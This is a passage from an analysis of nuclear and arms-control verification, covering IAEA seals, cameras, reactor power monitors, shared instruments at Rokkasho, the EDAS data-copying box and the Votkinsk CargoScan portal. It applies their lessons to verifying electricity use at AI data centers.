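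Combining monitoring measures helps most when they don't fail for the same reasons. Suppose a seal check and a review of camera images would each miss a particular intrusion one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if a power cut can disable both, the figure may be much closer to one in ten. A passive seal has no electronics, so it complements a camera better than a second camera on the same power supply would. The IAEA recently approved a dual system of this general kind for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

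Instruments also monitor only the places where inspectors expected something to happen. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that inspectors check whether a building still matches its declared design, since an altered layout can be a warning sign. A camera on a storeroom's only door gives much less assurance once the room has a second door.

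Unannounced inspections address a different problem, which is that a host that knows the dates can hide evidence of violations beforehand. The IAEA normally gives notice of a routine inspection, at least 24 hours for plants with the most sensitive material and a week for others. The model agreement also allows it to carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

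If inspectors come on four random days a year, an undeclared activity that lasts ten days has about a one in ten chance of coinciding with a visit, and one that lasts a month has a chance of nearly three in ten. Visits alone would therefore probably miss either one. Cameras and seals cover the days in between, and the random visits let inspectors examine the cameras and seals before anyone has had time to prepare.

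### Monitoring the power of research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. The neutrons can also turn uranium into plutonium, which is usable in weapons. The amount of plutonium depends on the reactor's design and energy output, so the IAEA tracks the thermal power of some research reactors with an instrument called the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor (ATPM).

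Water flows through the core, picks up heat and leaves at a higher temperature. Sensors on the cooling pipes measure the flow and the temperature on each side of the core. The power then follows from a standard formula:

*P* = *ṁ* × *c* × (*T*<sub>out</sub> − *T*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *P* is the thermal power, *ṁ* is the mass of water flowing past each second, *c* is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius (about 4.18 kilojoules), and *T*<sub>out</sub> and *T*<sub>in</sub> are the temperatures of the water leaving and entering the core. If 300 kilograms of water pass each second and warm up by 8 degrees Celsius, the power is 300 × 4.18 × 8, or about 10,000 kilowatts (10 megawatts). Adding up the power over time gives the total energy, so 30 days at this level comes to 300 megawatt-days.

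Inspectors compare that total with the operator's declaration. A reactor that ran at higher power than declared, or kept running during a declared shutdown, would show a surplus. As a rule of thumb, a reactor fueled with natural uranium makes up to about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day. Running at 25 megawatts for most of a year, it could make roughly 8 kilograms, the IAEA's benchmark for a first nuclear weapon. The agency therefore pays particular attention to research reactors above 25 megawatts.

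The measurement does not have to be very precise. In the example above, an error of 0.2 degrees in the temperature difference would throw off the power measurement by 2.5 percent. Over 300 days of operation, that is 75 megawatt-days, enough to hide perhaps 75 grams of plutonium, or about 1 percent of the 8-kilogram benchmark. An electricity meter at a large data center would need to be more precise, because an error of 2.5 percent on a 100-megawatt supply is 2.5 megawatts, enough to run more than a thousand AI chips continuously.

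Otherwise, both instruments measure a total that limits what the host could have done, and both must cover every path the heat or electricity can take. A second cooling loop without sensors would invalidate the reactor calculation, just as an unmetered cable would invalidate the data center's. The inspector may own the sensors, but the host owns and maintains the pipes or cables.

Neither the reactor power monitor nor an electricity meter shows what the operator used the facility for. The power monitor measures how much heat the reactor produced but not what the operator exposed to the neutrons. An operator could stay within the declared power and still use the reactor for something undeclared. Inspectors therefore also examine the fuel and may use cameras to follow what goes into and out of the core. At a data center, inspectors would likewise need more than a correct electricity total to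 learn what the chips had been computing.

Inspectors could also use the reactor formula to check the electricity meter. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center ends up as heat, and at many newer sites water carries much of that heat away. An inspector could measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water, calculate how much heat it removes, and compare that with the metered supply. If the water consistently removed more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the site would probably have a supply that the meter did not cover.

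## Instruments shared between the IAEA and plant operators

The IAEA mostly installs its own instruments, so a plant may have two scales or two sets of detectors measuring the same material. This is often impractical in large automated plants, so the agency shares some instruments with the operator or the national authority. Inspectors at a data center would face a similar choice, because the utility already has a meter there.

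### Why the IAEA shares instruments

The IAEA's inspectors first relied on operators' instruments because they had few of their own. In 1969, at West Valley in New York State, they inspected a reprocessing plant for the first time. Such plants dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, recall that the inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down their own readings from the operator's gauges. West Valley showed that the agency needed more measurements of its own.

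Automation has made it harder for inspectors to take their own measurements. In a modern reprocessing plant, radioactive solutions flow between tanks in sealed cells, and an inspector can't walk in with a portable instrument. A second set of sensors has to fit into the same cells and pipework as the operator's. Elsewhere, there may not be enough space for a second set. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) gives cranes and weighing scales as examples.

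Tolk and Zendel (2009) set out the case for sharing equipment in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*. The IAEA can split the cost of buying and running the equipment, and may obtain data that strictly independent instruments could not provide. Operators may find inspections less burdensome, and inspectors and technicians may receive less radiation. The pressure to save money remained a decade later, when Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) noted in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* that the IAEA's workload was growing faster than its budget.

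The agency also has a legal reason to share instruments, because INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, requires it to make full use of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and to avoid unnecessary duplication. The agreement also gives inspectors the right to make independent measurements. If inspectors want to install a second instrument beside the host's own and the host objects, each side can cite a provision of the agreement.

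### The objections and the rules

Tolk and Zendel also list reasons not to share. Outsiders may doubt that the IAEA's conclusions are independent if they come from the operator's equipment. The host learns exactly how well the instrument performs, including what it is likely to miss. If the host receives the data directly, it also knows when the instrument has failed, which they consider a particular problem with seals. Authenticating a shared instrument can cost more than the agency saves by sharing it.

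Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, describe how such costs arise. In one plant, long cables carried raw signals from the sensors to the electronics that digitized them, and the builders had not enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit. The plant had to be retrofitted with several hundred meters of conduit and sealed junction boxes. Inspectors then had to check the conduit and seals, which in some plants requires scaffolding. Putting the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work, because digitized data can be signed and then sent safely through an unprotected cable.

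The IAEA's policy on joint use took effect in April 2006. The head of the agency's safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and experts must analyze the vulnerabilities of the equipment as the parties will use it. This analysis is in addition to the one the agency requires for any new type of instrument.

Inspectors authenticate the equipment and close it with IAEA seals or with seals common to both parties. The operator may then open it only when an inspector is present. The IAEA must approve and install every software change, and its staff maintain the parts on which security depends. This spares the operator the cost of maintaining those parts, but if the instrument breaks down, the plant may have to wait for IAEA staff to come and repair it.

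The agency can use an operator's instrument that doesn't meet these rules, but only as supporting evidence or with extra safeguards. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings from paper chart recorders connected to 25 tanks. Nobody had authenticated the recorders, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that the operator would have had to work hard to falsify several of them consistently by hand. Digital records offer less protection, since one program could alter all of them at once.

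### "Why don't you trust us?"

Operators who agree to share equipment with the IAEA are often frustrated that they can't open it or see all its data. Tolk and Zendel report that these operators ask the agency, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would often allow them to alter the equipment or the data, and the agency's conclusions would then no longer be independent. Only the IAEA's Director General could tell staff to extend that much trust. Without that instruction, staff have to treat the operator as a potential adversary.

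They call this assumed adversary the "National Level Threat", essentially an operator backed by its government's resources. Analysts assume it knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy of the equipment to study. It employs expert cryptographers, can manufacture convincing replacements for damaged parts, and has plenty of time. It can also reach everything outside the sealed enclosures.

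The assumption would be realistic for an electricity meter. A state that runs the grid may own thousands of meters of the same commercial model, and its engineers may know that model better than the inspectors do. Keeping the design secret would therefore give little protection.

Operators sometimes ask whether anyone has tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment. Tolk and Zendel say that, without adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know". Their reasoning is sound, but it probably does little to persuade an operator who has just paid for the protection. A better reason to accept it, from Tolk and colleagues, is that errors in unauthenticated data can cause an honest plant to be suspected of diverting material.

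### Why the operator has to declare first

The IAEA generally avoids sharing data with operators, though almost every joint-use arrangement involves some sharing. When it shares readings, the operator should receive them only after making its declaration, because every measurement has some error and an operator that has already seen the inspector's reading can adjust its declaration to exploit that error.

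Suppose a tank holds 100 kilograms of plutonium. The inspector's instrument has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilograms, and inspectors investigate if the reading and the declaration differ by more than 1 kilogram. An honest operator with perfect records would face an investigation about once in 20 measurements.

A dishonest operator wants to leave 1.6 kilograms undeclared, so it plans to declare 98.4. If it has to declare first, it will avoid an investigation only if the instrument reads 99.4 kilograms or less. The chance of this is about 12 percent.

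If the operator can see the reading first, it takes no such risk. It declares honestly until the instrument reads 99.4 kilograms, then declares 98.4. The difference is exactly 1 kilogram, so nobody investigates. Data authentication doesn't help, because the reading is genuine and only the declaration is false. Inspectors who compared many declarations might eventually notice that the differences tended to be in the same direction, but by then material could be missing.

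Small measurement errors matter in a large plant. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing very roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. Its best tank instruments measure volume to within 0.05 percent. An error of that size, always in the same direction, would amount to about 4 kilograms of plutonium a year, half the IAEA's benchmark for a first weapon. The full uncertainty is larger because inspectors must also measure the plutonium concentration in the solution.

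The IAEA treats any data that leave a sealed enclosure unencrypted as already shared. By that standard, everything Sandia's seismic stations recorded would count as shared. Sharing mattered less for the test ban, because the host was not declaring a quantity that it could adjust to fit the readings.

### Rokkasho

The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987. The largest reprocessing plant it had continuously inspected until then, at Tokai in Japan, could handle only about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. Between 1988 and 1992, experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met in a forum called LASCAR, which Japan largely funded, to work out how inspectors could cope with a plant of Rokkasho's size. They preferred independent instruments but expected that limited money and space would sometimes force inspectors to use the operator's.

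The plant ended up with more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. The IAEA shared most of the main systems with Japan's national inspectorate, and some also with the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL). The table describes four of them, based on Ehinger and Johnson's account.

| System | Who shares it | How inspectors get their data |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors on the 12 most important tanks | IAEA and Japanese inspectorate | Their own authenticated pressure instruments, connected to the tanks' measuring tubes |
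| Monitors on 80 less important vessels | IAEA, Japanese inspectorate and JNFL | A signal split from JNFL's sensors and sent to inspectors' cabinets |
| 142 neutron detectors on the glove boxes that handle plutonium powder | IAEA, Japanese inspectorate and JNFL | A common data network, after calibration with known amounts of plutonium |
| Automatic sampling of tanks | IAEA and Japanese inspectorate, using JNFL's machinery | Inspectors' own sample containers and tracking sensors |

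The IAEA was thus most independent where an error would matter most. On the 12 main tanks, inspectors relied on JNFL for the tubes but not for the instruments that measured the pressure in them. Inspectors would have a similar arrangement at a data center if their electricity meter took its signal from the utility's instrument transformers.

The sampling system shows how inspectors can use a host's machinery without trusting it completely. JNFL's pneumatic tubes carry small containers at 20 meters per second to pick up samples and take them to a laboratory. Inspectors load their own containers, and their sensors along the tubes record when each one passes. If a container took an unexpected route or arrived late, the recorded times would show it. The samples go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese inspectorate.

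Authentication elsewhere in the plant combined sealed enclosures and cryptography with checks that were less technical. For example, inspectors could compare neighboring tanks, since solution that leaves one should arrive in the next. They could also visit at short notice and take random samples. The operator and the state had to wait for some of the data.

All this was expensive, though Ehinger and Johnson give no total. Most of the systems had few or no authentication features when installed, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The IAEA had planned to share JNFL's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but couldn't justify the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors instead check the drums at random with a gamma-ray instrument that they share only with the Japanese inspectorate. The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL divided the cost of the project. APLN's *Rokkasho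 Redux* reports that JNFL's estimate for building and operating the whole plant has risen several-fold, without any third-party analysis.

The documented difficulties between the parties mostly concerned design and timing. During commissioning, inspectors found that metal sheaths in the main input tank trapped air and caused false pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut them away, which took a great deal of time and money. The sampling system could not draw from enough tanks at once for the agency's needs, so inspectors settled for fewer samples taken more often, about every ten days. JNFL's contracts made design changes difficult, but the IAEA was also at fault because it could not state its requirements early. It also started work on its data software so late that JNFL had to change the format of its declarations.

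Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have independent instruments wherever possible. The project shared instruments partly to save money, but they think it might have been cheaper for the agency to own and control the equipment. They accept that some sharing will always be necessary in a crowded plant. They were writing in 2009, before the plant had entered full operation, so their judgment is based on designing, installing and testing the equipment.

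The IAEA still plans to share equipment extensively at J-MOX, a plant on the same site that will make reactor fuel from Rokkasho's plutonium. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues) describes a plan for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, with ownership split between the IAEA, the Japanese inspectorate and JNFL. The main change is that the parties started earlier. Since 2006, a joint committee has had to approve the requirements, designs and test results for shared equipment before work moves to the next stage.

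Starting early can leave inspectors with outdated equipment if the plant is delayed. Construction stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and resumed on the main building only in 2022. No one may install equipment until the Japanese regulator has finished its safety reviews, and JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry association, reports that one application covered about 500 pieces of equipment. Chew and colleagues warn that some of the inspectors' hardware may age in storage and that the software may be out of date before the plant opens.

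### Copying the operator's data at the source

Inspectors can take a secure copy of the data an operator's instrument sends, without taking control of the instrument. Sandia developed a device for this with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors check civil nuclear material in the European Union. With this device, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), the operator keeps its sensor, its computer and immediate access to its data.

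A small junction box sits in the cable between the sensor and the operator's computer, as close to the sensor as possible. The operator's signal passes through the box on continuous wires. The box reads the signal, adds the time and its own identity, signs and encrypts the result, and sends it to the inspector's computer. Thomas and Hymel (2016) explain in *AS41* that the electronics allow data to pass only toward the inspector. This reassures the operator that neither a fault in the box nor a message from the inspector can disturb the plant. The box also sends regular "heartbeat" messages so the inspector can tell a quiet sensor from a dead connection.

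Euratom and Sandia tried the system from March to November 2015 at the Westinghouse fuel factory at Springfields in England. They put two boxes at an entrance where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the raw material for the fuel, enter and leave. One copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a scale. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

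The trial had no errors in 1,361 events, so the true error rate under similar conditions is probably below about 0.2 percent. This is good evidence that the boxes copy reliably, but much weaker evidence about tampering, which was not among the trial's stated aims. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, list several weaknesses that the trial exposed. The box's clock reset whenever the power failed, and the box could not detect that someone had disconnected the operator's cable. It also lacked a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its cryptographic keys.

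Sandia addressed these problems in the next version, which has a backup battery and destroys its keys when it detects tampering. The parts cost about $370 per box when bought for ten boxes. That excludes labor, installation and the security review, which would probably cost far more.

Even a perfect copy of a sensor's readings is only as accurate as the sensor, so Thomas presents the system as a complement to independent instruments, useful for explaining anomalies and as a backup, not as a replacement.

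Inspectors can also learn more from a copy than the operator expects. In an Oak Ridge National Laboratory project described in *Authentication and Interpretation of Weight Data Collected from Accountability Scales*, analysts used authenticated scale data from a fuel company to work out how many full and empty cylinders it had weighed, along with other activities at the plant. Finch and colleagues therefore chose a type of plant that seals spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial, because the weights and movements its cranes record are unlikely to be sensitive. A data center's power readings would be much less suitable for sharing.

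### The IAEA and Euratom

The IAEA has also disagreed with another inspectorate, Euratom, over how to divide the work of inspection, including the use of shared instruments. They were not disputing the readings of any one device. Their safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, requires the IAEA to make independent measurements, but also to take account of Euratom's own system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

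At first, IAEA inspectors either observed Euratom's inspections or carried them out jointly. In *Safeguards in the European Union*, IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe how wasteful this became. The agency took more than 300 samples within Euratom in 1990, and they assume that Euratom took at least as many, though about half the total would have been enough. The two organizations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

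In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to use common instruments and to follow the principle of "one job, one person". Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its Board that a genuine partnership would be acceptable but that delegating the agency's tasks would not. The IAEA had to keep access to all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions.

The IAEA and Euratom tried to reconcile these aims in their arrangements for surveillance cameras at reactors. A Euratom inspector could install or remove a sealed camera unit with no one from the IAEA present. A device attached to the unit recorded its location, so the IAEA could check that it had been in the right place. Staff from both organizations then reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

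The savings were large. At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's effort fell from 450 to 65 person-days a year. Across the Euratom states covered by the agreement, it fell from about 3,000 to 1,200, partly because two large plants closed.

The legal argument has continued. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein credits the 1992 approach with making inspections more effective, but says that efforts to apply "one job, one person" without involving Euratom are legally complex and call for caution. Her view comes from one side, since she is a legal officer at the European Commission, which runs Euratom's inspections. IAEA safeguards agreements provide for arbitration, but no one has ever taken a case to a panel. The IAEA and Euratom work out their differences in a liaison committee, which meets at a senior level every year.

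### Sharing the utility's meter

If inspectors applied the IAEA's joint-use rules to the utility's meter at a data center, the utility would lose much of its control over the device. Inspectors would authenticate and seal it. The utility's technicians could not repair it without an inspector present, and the inspectorate would have to approve and install every software update. If the meter failed, the utility might have no billing data until an inspector arrived. It would probably want a second meter as a backup, which would eliminate most of the savings from sharing.

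The rule on withholding data would also cause trouble. The data center's operator would have to declare its electricity use before it or the state saw the readings, but a utility may need those readings within seconds to manage the grid. Automatic hourly declarations would shorten the delay but not remove it. Tolk and colleagues say joint use may not be appropriate where a delay causes the operator significant problems, which seems to be the case here.

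The parties might reasonably relax that rule for electricity, because seeing the readings early would help the host fairly little. If the meter were accurate to 0.2 percent, a host with a 100-megawatt supply could exploit the whole error to hide about 0.2 megawatts, enough for perhaps a hundred AI chips. Control over the housing and the wiring matters more than the timing of the data, because a host that could open the meter or route a cable around it could hide far more power.

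Inspectors would probably do better to rely on their own sealed meter and check it against a signed copy of the utility's readings. The utility would keep control of its meter, and a growing gap between the two sets of readings would give inspectors a reason to investigate. But if both meters took their signals from the same instrument transformers, a fault in the transformers could distort both sets of readings equally, and they would still agree.

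The host would also have to decide how much data the inspectors could copy. EDAS copies everything the sensor sends, which for a modern meter could include the detailed readings that a data center's security staff most want to protect. A box that passed on only daily totals would be easier for the host to accept, but it would need software to interpret and add up the readings. Both sides would have to examine that software before they could trust the box.

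## The American inspection post at the Votkinsk missile plant

From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors lived outside the gates of the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, a missile factory in the Ural Mountains, and checked what came out. They brought their own equipment, including a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. The Soviet Union negotiated in detail what the machine could image, much as the host of an AI data center would want to limit what an inspector's electricity meter could record. For a few weeks in 1990, the Soviet Union refused to let the inspectors use the machine.

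### Two missiles that looked alike

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometers, but not the SS-25, which could reach other continents. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. According to the official history by the On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), the American body that ran the inspections, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars.

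The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimeter difference while the missile was in a closed canister inside a closed railcar.

Under the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), a state could build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage did. The SS-25's first stage already relied on this exception, so its second stage had to look different from any stage of a banned missile. If inspectors could measure the second stage, they would know which missile was in the canister.

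### The bargain

Soviet negotiators in Geneva first proposed letting American inspectors at Votkinsk use approved sensors and imaging devices on departing railcars. Under the final terms, each state could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the fence, which was 4.7 kilometers long at Votkinsk, but could not enter the plant.

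Every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a single portal, which could have no more than one road and one rail line. The treaty allowed two other exits, but Votkinsk used neither. Eight times a year, the Americans could also have a missile canister opened for inspection. The negotiators added this because the United States worried that someone might put an SS-20 in an SS-25's canister.

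If, after the second year, neither country assembled any of these lookalike missiles for 12 months, both would lose the right to portal monitoring until assembly resumed.

The United States made no such missile, so strictly speaking it had nothing comparable to monitor. It reciprocated by opening Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987, to Soviet inspectors. They began work there on July 5, 1988, three days after the first American team reached Votkinsk. Their leader, Colonel Anatoly Samarin, told reporters they were there to verify that the plant shipped nothing the treaty banned. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and for more than a year the Soviet team checked them by eye and with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod.

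Magna may be a better parallel than Votkinsk for a company-owned data center. The Hercules Corporation was still making rocket motors inside the fence, and the American government had to train the company's managers and employees in the treaty and in security precautions. The head of the On-Site Inspection Agency praised Hercules's cooperation after what the agency's history calls a difficult start.

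The two posts were also linked in practice, because a host that made life hard for the other side's inspectors could expect the same treatment for its own inspectors. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American site commanders flew to Magna to see it for themselves.

Hughes Technical Services Company, a private contractor, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk, including technicians, linguists and cooks. A few military officers and civilian officials led them. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, described the routine in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the agency's history. Everyone, including Sanders, took 12-hour shifts watching the gate. They lived on about 2.5 acres and could leave only with an escort. They had to request each trip a full day ahead, and the Soviet side often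 refused.

### The checks on a departing vehicle

The two governments settled most of the procedures in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (text from the Federation of American Scientists), which they signed on December 21, 1989. At Votkinsk, the checks on a vehicle ran in this order.

1. The Soviet side declared it. At least 30 minutes before a railcar 14 meters or longer reached the portal, or a truck with a cargo section of that length, the inspectors learned that it was coming. The declaration also had to state whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.

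2. The inspectors measured it, at first by hand and later with rows of infrared beams beside the road and the track. Anything shorter than 14 meters could leave.

3. The treaty also let inspectors weigh vehicles, but the United States chose not to install scales. The memorandum dropped weighing and instead required the Soviet side to open every long vehicle so that inspectors could look inside. Either government could end this exchange with six months' notice.

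4. If the vehicle held a declared missile, inspectors measured its canister. They then attached the railcar to CargoScan, which pulled it past an X-ray beam.

5. On up to eight occasions a year, the Soviet side opened the front of the canister. The missile stayed inside while the inspectors looked at it and measured its second stage.

The Soviet side might also declare that a long vehicle leaving the plant held no missile. If the inspectors then found a container inside that was big enough for one, the Soviet side, which knew what the container held, had to demonstrate that there was no banned missile in it.

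The sequence depended on the fence, because a missile that left by an unknown route would have bypassed every instrument at the portal. Inspectors on patrol could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it.

### What CargoScan could see

CargoScan sent a thin, vertical fan of X-rays through the railcar to detectors on the far side. It built up an image slice by slice as the railcar moved past at 15 or 18 centimeters per second, depending on the frequency of the power supply. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimeters, so the 20-centimeter difference between the two second stages spanned about 28 pixels, more than enough to tell the missiles apart. The machine could also have recorded a good deal about how the SS-25, one of the most modern Soviet missiles, was built.

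The memorandum therefore limited the picture to a small part of the missile. Lengthwise, the picture could cover the 307 centimeters of the second stage's cylindrical section, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other. At the slower speed, the beam would be on for about 23 seconds. Vertically, the picture could include only a strip along the top of the missile and another along the bottom, excluding the middle 139 centimeters. The two strips showed where the straight sides of the casing began to curve at each end, which gave its length, but left out most of the inside of the motor.

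The Soviet side could check that the inspectors kept to these limits. Its staff put markers on the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off. They supplied the height settings for the detectors and confirmed that the Americans had applied them correctly. They could cover the rest of the missile with a shield, and could measure the X-rays with their own equipment whenever the machine was running. The inspectors could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviet staff.

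Soviet staff also fixed small radiation detectors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, to find out where the beam had gone. Between scans, both sides controlled the container that held these detectors. Before each scan, they picked two at random, exposed them to a known dose and read them together. If the picture was too wide, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviet side watched, and then repeat the scan.

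Nearly all of these protections worked without anyone having to examine the American software. Erasure was probably the weakest, because an onlooker cannot easily be sure that a computer has not kept a second copy. This may be why the Soviet complaints in 1990 included magnetic tape storage.

No physical shield could restrict an electricity meter in this way, because the meter needs the detailed readings to calculate even a daily total.

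### Who built, approved, powered and repaired the equipment

American companies built CargoScan. Bechtel National supplied the system, American Science and Engineering the imaging equipment, and Varian Associates the accelerator that produced the X-rays. Sandia National Laboratories' test site for monitoring gates and fences served as the prototype for the whole portal. A Soviet delegation examined a full-scale model of the equipment in Albuquerque in April 1988, before the treaty took effect.

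The Soviet side then had several chances to object. It received an inventory at least ten days before each shipment and could examine the contents, either where they entered the country or at Votkinsk. Cargo examined on entry continued to Votkinsk under both sides' seals. The Soviet side also received the installation drawings and operating manuals, and could watch the Americans install, test and run the equipment. If it established at any point that a device could do something the treaty did not require, the device had to leave the country.

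The inspectors could argue for a smaller instrument that the host rejected. When the two team leaders disagreed at the point of entry about whether an item was acceptable, each wrote down his view for his government, and the host could keep the item from the site in the meantime.

The Soviet Union could buy a radiation detector of the kind the inspectors used and study it, as hosts later could under START. But CargoScan filled its own building, and there was no spare to take apart. That may be why the rules for it relied so heavily on watching it operate.

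Soviet engineers built the CargoScan building, and the United States paid for it. The Soviet side paid for a second building, with controlled temperature and humidity, where inspectors could look into the railcars. The treaty required the host to supply electricity, water and fuel at the inspectors' expense, but let the inspectors install their own power sources. The Americans brought a 250-kilovolt-ampere generator with a 1,890-liter fuel tank, and batteries to supply power until it started. They could keep operating through a power cut, but in a long one they would have needed the host to deliver more fuel.

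The Americans also did their own repairs, and the Soviet side agreed not to interfere with the equipment or block access to it. The two governments settled in advance what would happen if CargoScan failed. If the inspectors could not fix it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the fault was caused by the Soviet side or by events beyond anyone's control, the railcar had to wait until the machine worked again. The inspectors therefore had good reason to keep spare parts, and the Soviet side had nothing to gain from breaking the machine.

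CargoScan had no data link to Washington. The machine stored its pictures at the portal, and each side kept a signed paper copy with the monthly report. But the inspectors had two direct telephone lines to the American embassy in Moscow, one with a fax machine, and a senior team member could travel to the embassy once a week with papers that Soviet officials had no right to inspect. The treaty also allowed data authentication devices, but the memorandum deferred them until the two sides had agreed on a design. Americans were at the console around the clock, so there was little need for cryptography to prove that a picture was genuine.

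### The dispute of March 1990

By June 1989 the inspectors were using their traffic lights, cameras and infrared beams, but not CargoScan, their X-ray machine. The treaty required the host to ensure that the other side could set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, by December 1988. At the start of 1990, CargoScan was more than a year behind that deadline.

In February the Americans declared the machine ready. Late that month, Soviet officials objected to how it stored data on magnetic tape, and raised concerns about joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each point by citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but the Soviets did not accept his answers.

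Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, says in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviet side worried about what powerful X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel, as well as what they might reveal. He adds that opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, were pointing to the delay as proof that nobody could verify such agreements.

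On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors took their usual measurements, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not accepted that CargoScan was ready. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into the heated inspection building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it while the two governments talked.

The railcar stayed for eight days. According to Lifflander, the Soviet Defense Ministry had threatened the factory with fines for late delivery. Plant officials put the bill at $27,000 and asked the Americans, half jokingly, to help pay it. An American newspaper column claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander, who was there, writes that the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the Americans threw a football around.

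On the evening of March 9, plant officials said that they were taking the railcar away and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Later that day, two more railcars with missiles left the plant. Inspectors measured them by hand, but the Soviet side again refused to let them be imaged with CargoScan.

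Lifflander remembers the order of events a little differently. In his account, the American commander asked for the canister to be opened first, and the Soviet side moved the railcar out only after the inspectors had shone their flashlights along the missile and counted three stages. This order makes the Soviet side look more cooperative than if it had opened the canister after announcing the railcar's removal. In both accounts, the inspectors saw inside.

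Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, with George Look leading the Americans and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry leading the Soviets. After five days they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept CargoScan within the terms of the memorandum. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles.

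Both accounts are American and report the Soviet reasons at second hand, but the objections do not look like a mere pretext. The memorandum was only ten weeks old when the railcar came out. The two sides still had to test the radiation detectors that would monitor the edges of the beam, and to agree on objective criteria for deciding whether the machine had caused a poor image. An honest host could reasonably have wanted these things settled before anyone sent X-rays through a fueled missile, though a host that was hiding something could have made the same arguments.

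The four-hour rule did not apply, because it covered a machine that had broken down. The two sides had not agreed what would happen to a railcar if they disagreed about whether the machine was ready to use. An agreement on electricity meters would also need a rule for the period between the host letting a meter in and accepting it.

The United States eventually classed the incident as an "ambiguity", not a violation, according to Lifflander. That choice probably helped both sides treat the remaining differences as technical.

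### How well the other checks covered the gap

CargoScan came into use almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. Until then, inspectors had only the measurements and the eight openings a year, and they could not tell from a canister's external measurements which missile was inside.

The openings offered limited protection. In a hypothetical year when the plant shipped 80 missiles and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random, they would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding a single hidden SS-20. If ten of the 80 had been SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about two in three.

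Whether that was good enough depends on what the treaty needed. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who told the Senate that he had high but not perfect confidence of detecting a militarily meaningful force. The openings could deter a host from rebuilding such a force through Votkinsk, but they could not rule out one or two missiles. CargoScan was meant to fix this by checking every declared missile, and the American government did not consider the monitoring fully operational until CargoScan was running.

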